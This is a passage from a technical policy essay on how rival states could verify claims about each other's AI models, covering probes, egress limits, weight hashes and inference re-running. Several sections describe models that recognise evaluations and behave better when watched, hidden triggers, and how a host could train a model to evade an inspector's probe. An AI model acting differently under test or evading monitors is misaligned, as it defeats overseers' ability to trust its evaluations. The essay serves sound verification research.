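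Researchers can get round this by fitting a translation between the models. They run the same texts through models A and B and find a matrix *M* and a vector *c* such that *h_A ≈ M h_B + c*. Putting this into the score of a probe built on model A gives

*w·h_A + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)*,

so *Mᵀw* is the translated probe for model B.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested translated probes for truthfulness and sentiment on three open models from different families. The translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe had an AUROC of 0.90, the translated one would score between 0.82 and 0.86. Steering directions kept less of their effect than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, although only three of the twelve were conclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and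 Becker had set beforehand.

Fitting *M* requires activations from both models, and the inspecting state has none from the host's model. Other methods have the same requirement. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found that models agree approximately up to a rotation, but calculating that rotation requires internal vectors from both models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a map learned from both models' activations to transfer steering directions between two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

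Sadeghi and Becker fitted their translation on neutral text, with no examples of the concepts they were probing for. A host that agreed to release activations only on harmless sentences might therefore let the inspecting state use its own probe. But this requires the host's cooperation, and the activations might reveal other things.

### Testing predictions through the public interface

The other check is to work out what an outsider should see if the finding is true, then look for it. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues show how this can work in *Why Did My Model Do That?*. They studied open models but used only prompts and outputs, as an outsider would with a closed one. In one experiment, they asked Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to improve a company's funding email. The company's files showed that its main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority, and the model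 added a warning to investors in 65% of runs.

If a possible motive contributes to the warnings, removing the matching content from the prompt should make them rarer. Replacing the surveillance material with something mundane reduced the warning rate to 0%, and removing only the ethical content reduced it to 35%, roughly three times the effect of any other single change. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after the researchers had removed several other motives, so an inspector who varied one factor at a time would have missed the country's effect. Singh and colleagues also warn that it is hard to know what an edit to a prompt has really changed.

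Some findings concern behavior that is easy to spot in a model's output. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluation but not in deployment. An outsider could test for this by counting the type hints, but ordinary models seldom behave so distinctively.

In the running example, the host claims that its model shows unspoken awareness in 6.5% of transcripts. By itself, this predicts only that the replies won't mention a test, which would also be true of a model with no awareness. The inspecting state has to add an assumption about how awareness affects the model's behavior. Suppose the model misbehaves in 5% of transcripts where it is unaware of a test, and never where it is aware. The overall rate of misbehavior should then be 5% × 93.5%, or about 4.7%.

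The inspecting state cannot switch off the model's awareness of being tested, but it may be able to increase that awareness by adding details that make a scenario look staged, such as placeholder names. If these raise awareness to 60%, misbehaviour should fall to 5% × 40%, or 2.0%. An experiment with about 700 conversations in each group would detect that fall four times out of five at the 5% significance level, and would be cheap to run. It also needs a group with equally odd details that do not suggest a test, because oddness alone might change the model's behaviour.

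If the results matched the predictions exactly, they would support the claim that the model behaves better when a scenario looks like a test, but not the figure of 6.5%. If the model misbehaved in 6.7% of unaware transcripts, and the added details raised awareness from 30% to 70%, the inspecting state would see the same 4.7% and 2.0%. Through the interface, it can measure only the product of the share of transcripts without awareness and the rate of misbehaviour in them, not either number separately.

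The inspecting state could also ask the model whether each transcript looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides an open tool for measuring how reliably models recognise evaluations. If the host publishes the list of transcripts that its probe flagged, the model should answer "yes" to those more often than to the rest. Suppose it answers "yes" to 90% of the transcripts where it was already aware of being tested and 30% of the others. Since nearly half the flags are false alarms, it would answer "yes" to about 62% of the flagged transcripts and 31% of the rest.

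A gap that large would be easy to detect, and hard to explain if the probe were measuring nothing. But the gap could also arise if the flagged transcripts merely look more like tests and the model considers whether it is being tested only when asked. The host could train the model to answer no when asked. Any test through the interface also assumes that the host is serving the model it made the claim about.

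### Findings that predict nothing visible

Some internal signals leave little trace in the output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an AI judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and those of a probe on the model's activations never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for most of the models it was no better than for a random direction. A reader could not have told from the replies which prompts scored high on the probe. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made models mention evaluation more, so the signal can affect the output, but that test required access to the internals.

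Awareness may also have no effect on the behaviour being tested. Singh and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 sent its warnings roughly as often when it had remarked that the situation might be a test as when it had not. If the host's model were like this, the experiment with staged details would find no difference even if the host's claim were true. A negative result would therefore show that either the finding or the added assumption was wrong, but not which.

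The inspecting state usually can't use a model's output to check a finding about where the model stores some piece of information, because a different internal arrangement could produce the same text. It can test a finding that the model has a hidden trigger, but only if it knows the trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token phrases, far too many to try.

A claim that the model has no hidden awareness of being tested is the hardest to check from outside. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no verbalized awareness in most of the open models it surveyed, and notes that monitoring outputs will miss any awareness that a model acts on without mentioning. Anthropic similarly says of its own audits that choosing transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

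### Which models each country can open up

The United States can check more on its own than China can, because many leading Chinese models have public weights and the leading American ones do not. Moonshot, for instance, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and later published its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Chinese researchers can examine American open models such as Meta's Llama or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but Beijing would worry more about the closed ones.

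Western governments already test Chinese models without asking permission. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Both evaluations tested capabilities, but when a model's weights are published, a government can also study its internals.

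A state can search a rival's open-weight model for political bias on a small budget. *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model* describes how a former trader, about a month into learning the field, looked for directions in Kimi K2.5 associated with bias towards the Chinese Communist Party. Steering the model along these directions cut the share of biased answers to English prompts from about half to 7%. The work cost $650 in rented computing, and the trader thought a repeat would cost at most $150. Steering worked much less well in Chinese. The trader guesses that the developer added the bias in English deliberately, while the bias in Chinese also comes from the model's training text.

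The write-up reports no control with unrelated directions, which may matter a good deal. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's steering experiments on GLM-5, another open Chinese model. According to Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a direction representing which shelf a book was on changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one meant to suppress test awareness. If so, unrelated directions do not always have effects as modest as those in Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. The team could run this test only because GLM-5's weights were public.

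Public weights also allow direct comparisons between countries' models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes how Anthropic compared Qwen and Llama. The researchers trained a single dictionary on 100 million matched pairs of activations, reserving some features for each model and sharing the rest. A feature reserved for Qwen could not help reconstruct Llama's activations, so it might reflect a real difference between the models. Steering with the party-alignment feature turned Qwen's censorship up or down, as expected if the label was right.

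On artificial data with known answers, this design generally found more of the real differences than a standard one but also raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good tradeoff for safety audits, but a government about to accuse a rival might disagree. The method also needs activations from both models, so an American laboratory can compare its own closed model with an open Chinese one, but a Chinese laboratory cannot compare its own model with a closed American one.

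A finding about one open model may not hold for models made from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which CTGT, an American company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to Beijing. On 152 pairs of prompts, the new model did not inherit this censorship. The experiment covered one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. However, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a party-alignment feature in a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further. The inspecting state therefore has to examine the particular version it is worried about. It also could not rely on a surrogate trained on a closed model's outputs to be faithful, and the host would regard such training as a leak.

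None of these methods gives direct evidence about a model that its developer has not released. Even a model intended for release is unavailable during training and testing, and one built for a government's own use may never become public. In these cases, the inspecting state has no weights to examine and no interface to query. It can study a surrogate model, but it cannot check whether the surrogate even gives the same answers.

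## Agreeing how much information may leave

Direct evidence about an unreleased model requires a test on the model itself, and at least the result has to leave the host's computers. The two states therefore need an egress rule that sets what data may leave and how much. The rule has to let out enough for the inspecting state to interpret the result, but not so much that the host gives away the model or the methods behind it.

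### What each side has to hide

A host's secrets include much more than the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists the architecture, the training methods and data, the procedure for generating answers and the details of any safeguards. Most of these would help a competitor build a better model, and details of the safeguards would help an attacker get round them.

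The inspecting state has secrets too. It has to hide its test prompts until the run, because a host that saw them early could train the model to give clean results on them. It also has reason to hide its detection methods. A host that knew the inspecting state's probe could train the model until the probe's scores stayed low, and the model might still recognise tests in a way the probe misses. Prompts about hacking or weapons can also reveal what the inspecting state knows about those subjects.

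Knowledge of the model's weaknesses is more awkward to use. Suppose the inspecting state's intelligence service has found a phrase that makes the host's model drop its safeguards. Using the phrase would make the test stronger, but the host would see it and fix the fault. That would make the model safer, but the intelligence service would lose something it values, so it may refuse to let the inspectors use the phrase.

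Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of a company exploiting its knowledge of a test. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emissions controls at all other times. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the computers the evaluation runs on.

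*P_H* is the information the host wants to keep private, and *R_I* is the information the inspecting state needs from the host. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap (*P_H ∩ R_I* is not empty). Bucknall and colleagues call the problem mutual if there is also overlap between *P_I*, what the inspecting state wants to keep private, and *R_H*, what the host needs from it. The running example has both overlaps. The inspecting state needs to learn something about the activations at layer 60, which the host wants to hide. The host wants to read the 10,000 transcripts before running them, in case some are attempts to extract secrets, but the inspecting state wants to hide the transcripts.

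Current arrangements mostly protect the developer. Outside evaluators usually work through the developer's interface, so the developer can record every prompt. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no records, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

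One objection to secrecy is that it makes evaluations worse, because developers know their models best. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues agree but think auditors could get much of the same benefit from deeper access. The case for secrecy is stronger between rival states, because the inspecting state has little reason to trust the host's advice on where to look.

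### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the general aim "structured transparency", which means letting agreed people learn agreed facts and nothing more. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog shows whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it.

Information is hard to control once it is shared, because whoever receives it can copy it. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Facts also tend to come bundled together. A driving licence proves its holder's age, but showing it also reveals everything else on the card, and nobody would accept a birth date cut out of it. A list of activations has the same problem, because any sign that the model recognises it is being tested is mixed with whatever else it has computed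 about the text. A trusted third party could examine the whole list and report only one fact, but someone would then have to monitor that party.

Trask and colleagues divide the aim into five guarantees. The table applies them to the running example.

| Guarantee | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The host does not see the transcripts, and the inspecting state does not see the weights |
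| Output privacy | The inspecting state cannot work back from the result to the host's secrets |
| Input verification | The weights and transcripts are the agreed ones |
| Output verification | The result comes from the agreed probe, run correctly |
| Flow governance | Neither state can change the rules alone |

An egress rule mainly provides output privacy. It also makes verification harder, because the inspecting state has less to check when results reveal less. Trask and colleagues think that cryptography and secure hardware can reduce this conflict by letting an auditor's program examine data that the auditor never sees. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, apply the same five guarantees to tests of a model's internals. Their suggestions include narrow interfaces, random noise in the results and limits on bandwidth.

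### The leakage sum

With 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and two bytes per activation, every token in the running example produces

*100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes*

of activations. The 10,000 transcripts contain 10 million tokens, which gives about 33 terabytes. The other sizes follow by leaving things out.

| What leaves | Size | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 1 TB | 1 |
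| All activations | 33 TB | 33 times |
| Layer 60, every token | 330 GB | 1/3 |
| Layer 60, last token before the reply | 330 MB | 1/3,000 |
| One 4-byte score per transcript | 40 kB | 1/25 million |
| One yes-or-no flag per transcript | 1.25 kB | 1/800 million |
| The number of flagged transcripts | 14 bits | 1/570 billion |

Raw activations can take up more space than the model's weights, because they grow with every token the model reads while the weights stay the same size. About 305 transcripts produce a terabyte of activations. The count is a whole number from 0 to 10,000, so it fits in just 14 bits, which can represent 16,384 different numbers.

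These sizes set a firm upper limit on how much of the weights each test can leak. An output of *n* bits can take at most 2^*n* values, so it cannot carry more than *n* bits of the weights, even if the inspecting state has hidden malicious code in its analysis. Copying the whole model would require 25 million tests at 40 kB each, or about 3,000 at 330 MB each. The limit applies to everything the recipient can observe, including when the result arrives, so the result should be released at a fixed time.

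### Why counting bytes is not enough

Some secrets take very few bits to write down. The width of the model, 16,384, takes 15 bits, only one more than the count of flagged transcripts. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that insights about algorithms can leak through conversations or a visible screen. It estimates that better algorithms roughly triple effective computing power each year, so a few pages of notes could help a rival a great deal.

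Text is also more useful than its size suggests, because a developer can train one model to imitate another's outputs, a technique called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to the campaigns' scale, their targeting of restricted capabilities and their use of proxies to get round the American companies' terms.

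China's foreign ministry rejected the claims, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The exchange came shortly before planned talks, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Two months later, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs to train Chinese ones, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported. The review supports the claim that Chinese developers train on American outputs, but it does not show whether doing so is wrong.

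At about four bytes per token, a billion tokens is 4 GB, or 1/250 of the weights in the running example. An imitator can therefore gain a lot from far less data than the model contains. One inspection would add little to this, since 10,000 replies of 500 tokens each come to 5 million tokens, but the inspecting state chooses the prompts and could aim them all at one valuable skill. The simplest protection is to keep all generated text on the host's premises. This is possible because the probe reads the token before the reply, and a program on the premises can confirm that no reply mentions a test. Activations need at least as much protection, because an imitator can train on them too, with thousands of numbers to match at each token instead of a single word.

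In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used output probabilities to recover undisclosed details of commercial models, including their width, *d*, which is the number of final activations. A model may score 100,000 or more possible next tokens, but it computes all the scores from these *d* activations, so the scores follow a pattern that reveals *d*. Bucknall and colleagues think that legal agreements with evaluators could manage the risk, and that developers might one day detect such attacks automatically from the pattern of queries. Some public interfaces, including those for Claude and GPT-5, withhold the probabilities.

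A better measure than size would be what a recipient could do with each kind of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) attempt this in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Their access–risk matrix has a row for each kind of access and a column for each kind of harm, and rates most combinations low, medium or high. A high rating means that the harm would be much more difficult to cause without that access. The table shows part of the matrix.

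| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from knowledge of its methods | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Low | Not rated | High |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium |

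Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, so a host should be more cautious about a steering experiment than a probe, even if their results are the same size. Evaluation results carry some risk because they show what the model can do and where its defences are weak.

The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They cover only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and a host would presumably rate a rival government higher on most of these risks. Several of the proposed safeguards would also be of little use against a rival government. For example, no court could enforce contract clauses on intellectual property and the destruction of data against one.

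### Egress rules and what they cost

The strictest practical rule fixes the output format in advance. In the running example, the inspecting state needs the number of flags in each of three sets: the 10,000 test transcripts, 10,000 ordinary transcripts and 500 known cases of test awareness. These three counts take 14 + 14 + 9 = 37 bits, less than five bytes, and are enough to calculate the corrected rate.

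If only the total count is reported, the inspecting state cannot find out why the probe flagged the transcripts it did, for example whether it was responding to fiction. The two states could agree on separate counts for 20 categories of 500 transcripts each, such as short stories or multiple-choice questions, which would take only 180 bits. But the sampling error would be about 3.5 percentage points in each category, compared with 0.8 for the whole set, and the inspecting state would catch only the faults it had thought of beforehand.

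With a fixed format, the inspecting state can still derive a new probe, which is the strongest kind of reproduction. Its program can build the probe from the state's own examples, apply it on the host's premises, and send out the same three counts. If the new probe fails, though, the inspecting state can't look at the activations to learn whether its examples were bad or the host's claim was false.

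Where the agreement allows individual scores, rounding them removes most of the space in which somebody could hide data. A 4-byte score has 32 bits, but an inspector rarely needs more than 8. Over 10,000 transcripts, the other 24 bits add up to 30 kB, enough for about 5,000 words describing the model's architecture. Rounding each score to one of 256 levels removes those bits, and the inspecting state loses very little useful detail except in scores close to the threshold. Rounding the count is less worthwhile, because giving it to the nearest hundred removes only 7 bits but can shift the corrected rate by nearly 0.7 points, a third of the margin that the pass mark allows.

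Adding random noise to the count protects individual transcripts. Without it, the inspecting state could run the count twice, leaving out one transcript the second time, and see whether the total fell. By repeating this, it could learn which prompts the model recognises as tests. Differential privacy, one of the methods Tlaie and Farrell recommend, adds enough noise that adding or removing any one transcript changes the probability of each possible result by at most a factor of *e^ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, and the usual form of noise has a standard deviation of about 14 transcripts, or 0.2 points in the corrected rate.

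That is a small loss of accuracy for one count. But the inspecting state could remove most of the noise by repeating the count 100 times and averaging the results, so the rule also needs to limit repetition. Neither state should control the random numbers alone, because a dishonest host could use them to push the result in its favour, and a dishonest inspecting state could use them to smuggle out data. This kind of noise does not hide the model's architecture.

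Query limits restrict the number of transcripts, probes or runs. A cap on transcripts quickly weakens the test. Cutting the number from 10,000 to 1,000 raises the sampling error from 0.8 to about 2.5 points, which is more than the margin in the pass mark. A steering experiment of the size worked out earlier would need about 4,400 conversations.

A cap on the number of probes matters more to the host. Each score *w·h + b* is one equation about the activation list *h*. If the inspecting state may choose *w*, 16,384 well-chosen probes on the same transcript are enough to solve for all of *h*, so small outputs can add up to the raw activations that the rule was meant to keep in. A cap of 30 probes would give the inspecting state at most 30 such equations per transcript. But trying all 36 of Noël's probe directions at five layers would take 180 probes, so the inspecting state would have to do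 most of its exploring on a surrogate, where the best layer may well be different.

Many hosts would also want to review the results before release. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing the pattern of queries and logging each session. Bucknall and colleagues describe a proposed auditing interface in which the model's owner would have to read and approve all the auditor's code. A host with that power learns the inspecting state's methods, sees the result first and may be able to suppress it. If the agreement let the host withhold up to 10% of the scores on security grounds, the host could withhold every flagged score without breaking the rules, because the probe flags only about 9.9% of the transcripts. A safer rule would let the reviewer check only that the output has the agreed format, and would count the test as incomplete if the reviewer refused to release the output.

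The last kind of rule limits how fast data can leave. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind with Claude Opus 4, reasoning that the weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to move them and would probably set off an alarm. The preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing security that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. It places the weights in an isolated part of the network and uses hardware to cap the outbound data rate, so the cap holds even if nobody notices the theft.

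Thiergart and colleagues have not set the thresholds. If the host capped transfers at about 250,000 bits per second, copying its 1 TB model would take a year. Sending the 40 kB of scores would take just over a second, and sending the last-token activations from layer 60 would take about three hours. The layer 60 activations for every token would take four months, and the full set of activations 33 years. A description of the architecture could be sent within a second, so a speed limit can't replace rules about content.

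Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and call for other controls where it is not. The assumption holds for scores and counts but fails for findings about features, because training a dictionary takes so many activations. Ghosh and colleagues got only a partial match with 50 million tokens. That many tokens would produce 1.6 TB of activations from layer 60 alone, which is more data than the whole model. For the inspecting state to train its own dictionary, the host would have to either release more data than the weights contain or allow the training to run where the weights are.

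## Making sure the model tested is the model in question

Even a perfect analysis proves nothing about the model in question if the host runs it on a different one. The inspecting state never sees the weights, and a count of flagged transcripts looks much the same whichever model produced it. This problem arises with remote access, secure enclaves, visiting inspectors and cryptographic proofs. The substitute may be very similar to the real model. The table shows the main possibilities for the running example.

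| What the host presents | How it could distort the result |
|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint (a copy saved during training) | The model's awareness of tests may have grown since then |
| A retrained copy | A little extra training could teach the model to keep the probe's score low |
| A compressed version, with 4-bit weights instead of 8-bit ones | The activations shift, so the agreed error rates may no longer hold |
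| The bare model, without its system prompt, tools and filters | The deployed system prompt may make the model more or less likely to suspect a test |
| A sibling of an undeclared model | The result is correct, but the host uses the other model for the work that matters |

Some mismatches have innocent causes. Companies often compress models to save money, and a host may have updated its model since making the claim.

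### Committing to the weights

Before the test, the host publishes a commitment, which is a hash of the weights file. The host computes it with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing even one weight gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, or to work back from the hash to the weights. At the test, a program hashes the file again as it loads and stops if the hash differs from the published one.

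The hash is 32 bytes long and leaks almost nothing about the weights. However, a rival with a stolen copy could hash it to confirm that it was genuine. The host can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the file before hashing it, and giving that number only to the program that does the check.

The host has to publish the hash before it learns anything about the inspecting state's prompts or probe, or it could retrain the model to pass. It also has to state which model the hash belongs to. If it published ten hashes without labels, it could wait and present whichever model was least dangerous.

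Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, so the 1 TB model in the running example might take most of an hour. They move the work to the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the model, and use a Merkle tree. The program splits the file into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. With 1 MB pieces, the tree for the 1 TB model has about 20 levels, and 20 hashes (640 bytes) can prove that a given piece belongs to the committed file. After a small update, the program rehashes only the pieces that changed and the branches above them.

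A hash doesn't show how similar two files are. The 8-bit version of a model and its 16-bit original have unrelated hashes, so the host must commit to the version it deploys and make a new commitment after every round of retraining. It can hash the system prompt, tool definitions and filters in the same way.

The check at loading is only as trustworthy as the computer that performs it, since a dishonest host's machine could display the expected hash no matter which weights it had loaded. Someone could also swap the weights between the check and the computation. Spoczynski and Melara propose closing that gap by doing both on the same chip, with attestation from the hardware, but this part of their design depends on Intel features that were not yet available to them.

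A bigger problem is that a hash identifies a file but doesn't show that anyone uses it. The host could commit to a harmless model, load that model for every inspection, and run its public service or military planning on a different one.

### Re-running real traffic

To check that the host uses the committed model in practice, the two states can record prompts and replies while the host's system is running, then re-run a random sample on the committed weights and compare the results. The host must commit to the records before it learns which ones the inspecting state will choose. Otherwise it could replace any that wouldn't match.

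If another model handles a share *p* of the traffic, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations include at least one of its replies is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*.

A sample of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of including a reply from a substitute model that handles 1% of conversations. If the substitute handles only 0.1%, the same chance requires a sample of 3,000. Cankaya (2026) points out in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the total amount of traffic has almost no effect on the sample size needed. By his estimation method, re-running 3,000 conversations of 1,500 tokens each on the model in the running example would occupy at least 65 server processors for a day and require no specialised AI chips.

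But random sampling is likely to miss a model that is rarely used. If the host used a second model for one in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of including any of them. Those few conversations might be the ones the inspecting state cares about most.

Re-running also requires the weights. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) state in *DiFR* that their methods cannot help an outsider check a provider that keeps its weights closed. In a check between rivals, the re-run therefore has to take place on the host's premises, in a setting both states trust, and only the verdict can leave.

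### Why identical models give different numbers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model performs a huge number of additions for every token, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests the machine is processing.

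The differences are small, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose its most likely token. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. No service's outputs exactly matched those of the copies. An inspector who required identical text would often accuse honest hosts.

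### Telling rounding from substitution

One solution is to compare activations and allow for small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. It compresses each set into 258 bytes, or about 4 kB for a 500-token reply. The checker recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 differ in their exponent, roughly their order of magnitude. It rejects the reply if more than 38 do, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

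At most 28 exponents differed between honest runs on different chips and software, compared with at least 125 when another model had produced the reply. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt changed at least 67, even when the instruction was only a few words long, so the test can also expose a missing system prompt. Ong and colleagues had no false positives or false negatives in their experiments, but they warn that 8-bit compression is hard to distinguish from ordinary rounding. A dishonest host would probably choose a slightly retrained copy of the model, which they say is much harder to detect than a different model.

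A host could also get around activation fingerprints by generating its replies with an undeclared model, then running the finished text through the committed model and recording those activations. The activations would match perfectly because the committed model did process the text, even though it didn't write it.

Karvonen and colleagues close much of this loophole by checking how the model chose each token. Many systems add random noise to every possible token's score and pick the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so a checker with the same seed can recreate it. If *ℓ* is a token's score, *g* its noise and *T* the temperature (a setting for how random the replies are), each token's total is

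*z = ℓ + T·g*.

The checker subtracts the total for the recorded token from the highest total it computes. This gap is zero when the recorded token has the highest total, as it did for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. Rounding occasionally produces small gaps, while a different model produces larger or more frequent ones.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. After 300 tokens, it separated 4-bit versions from the originals almost perfectly, with an area under the curve above 0.999 at a false positive rate of 1%. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory of the conversation, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second method, which compares compressed activations, detected 4-bit compression after two tokens. The experiments did not include retrained copies.

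The results depend on which differences count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed several types of hardware, their basic score no longer reliably distinguished a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in the largest model. One widely used software library differed from the reference about as much as a model with compressed working memory did. A host could make cheating harder to detect by insisting on a long list of permitted chips and software, so the two states should agree on a short one.

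False alarms can also outnumber real detections. If the test wrongly flags 1% of conversations with the genuine model, a sample of 3,000 will produce about 30 false alarms, while a substitute that handles 0.1% of traffic will account for about three conversations. The inspecting state would then need a second, more precise test for the flagged conversations.

Exact re-running would avoid most of this. Cankaya argues that the differences between runs are usually predictable if the host records the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divides the model among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together at each step. He wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. On a text of 4,000 tokens, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values he compared in one attention block of Qwen3-4B.

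With exact matching, even slight retraining should show up, because almost any change to the weights changes some of the numbers. But Cankaya's program is only a proof of concept, on a model 250 times smaller than the one in the running example. It imitates only Nvidia chips, so it would need new profiles for a Chinese host that used domestic ones. A few programs also add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so nobody can replay them exactly, as Cankaya found with Kimi K2 Thinking. An agreement would have to rule out such programs.

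### Comparing text alone

If the host won't allow re-runs, the inspecting state can still compare text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to the same prompts from two sources and count the positions at which pairs of replies have the same token. If *A* is the average number of matches within the first source, *B* within the second and *C* between the two, the test statistic is

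*A + B − 2C*.

This measure is close to zero if both sources use the same model, and larger if replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source.

With about 250 replies from each source and a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. It also detected a lightly retrained Llama model more than half the time. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, it flagged 11, though only one or two would be expected by chance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on resold access to closed models, and one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed statistically from the official model's. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) extends such auditing to mixed traffic and estimates the share of replies that come from a substitute.

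Cai and colleagues got much weaker results. With the same kind of test, they detected compressed copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The test worked better for larger models, but did no better than chance when the compressed copy answered only a fifth of the requests. They also trained classifiers to tell compressed models' text from the originals', but these were only 48% to 52% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. A provider that recognises the test prompts can defeat any such method by sending those prompts to the genuine model.

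A text comparison could still be useful to an inspecting state. The state could collect replies through the host's public interface, using accounts that the host can't identify, and bring them to the test site. A program there would generate replies from the committed model, compare the two sets and release only the verdict. This would probably detect a completely different model but often miss a compressed or slightly retrained one. It can't be used for a model with no public interface.

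### MIRI's design for rivals

All these tests need records that the host cannot doctor and a place to examine them. In 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a working draft that tries to provide both. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that the two parties are states with the best hacking capabilities in the world, and that each will cheat if it expects to get away with it. The system would work as follows:

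1. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of the host's AI servers and hash it. Only the hashes go to the inspecting state. The host recomputes them to make sure that the taps send nothing else.
2. The host stores the traffic itself, along with a list of what each part contains.
3. At any later time, the inspecting state can choose hashes at random and demand the traffic behind them.
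4. The host sends that traffic, the weights and the recorded settings into a sealed room on its own site. There, at least three separate computers re-run the work. The host, the inspecting state and a third party each trust one of them.
5. If the computers agree, a short result in a fixed format leaves the room, and both states see it.

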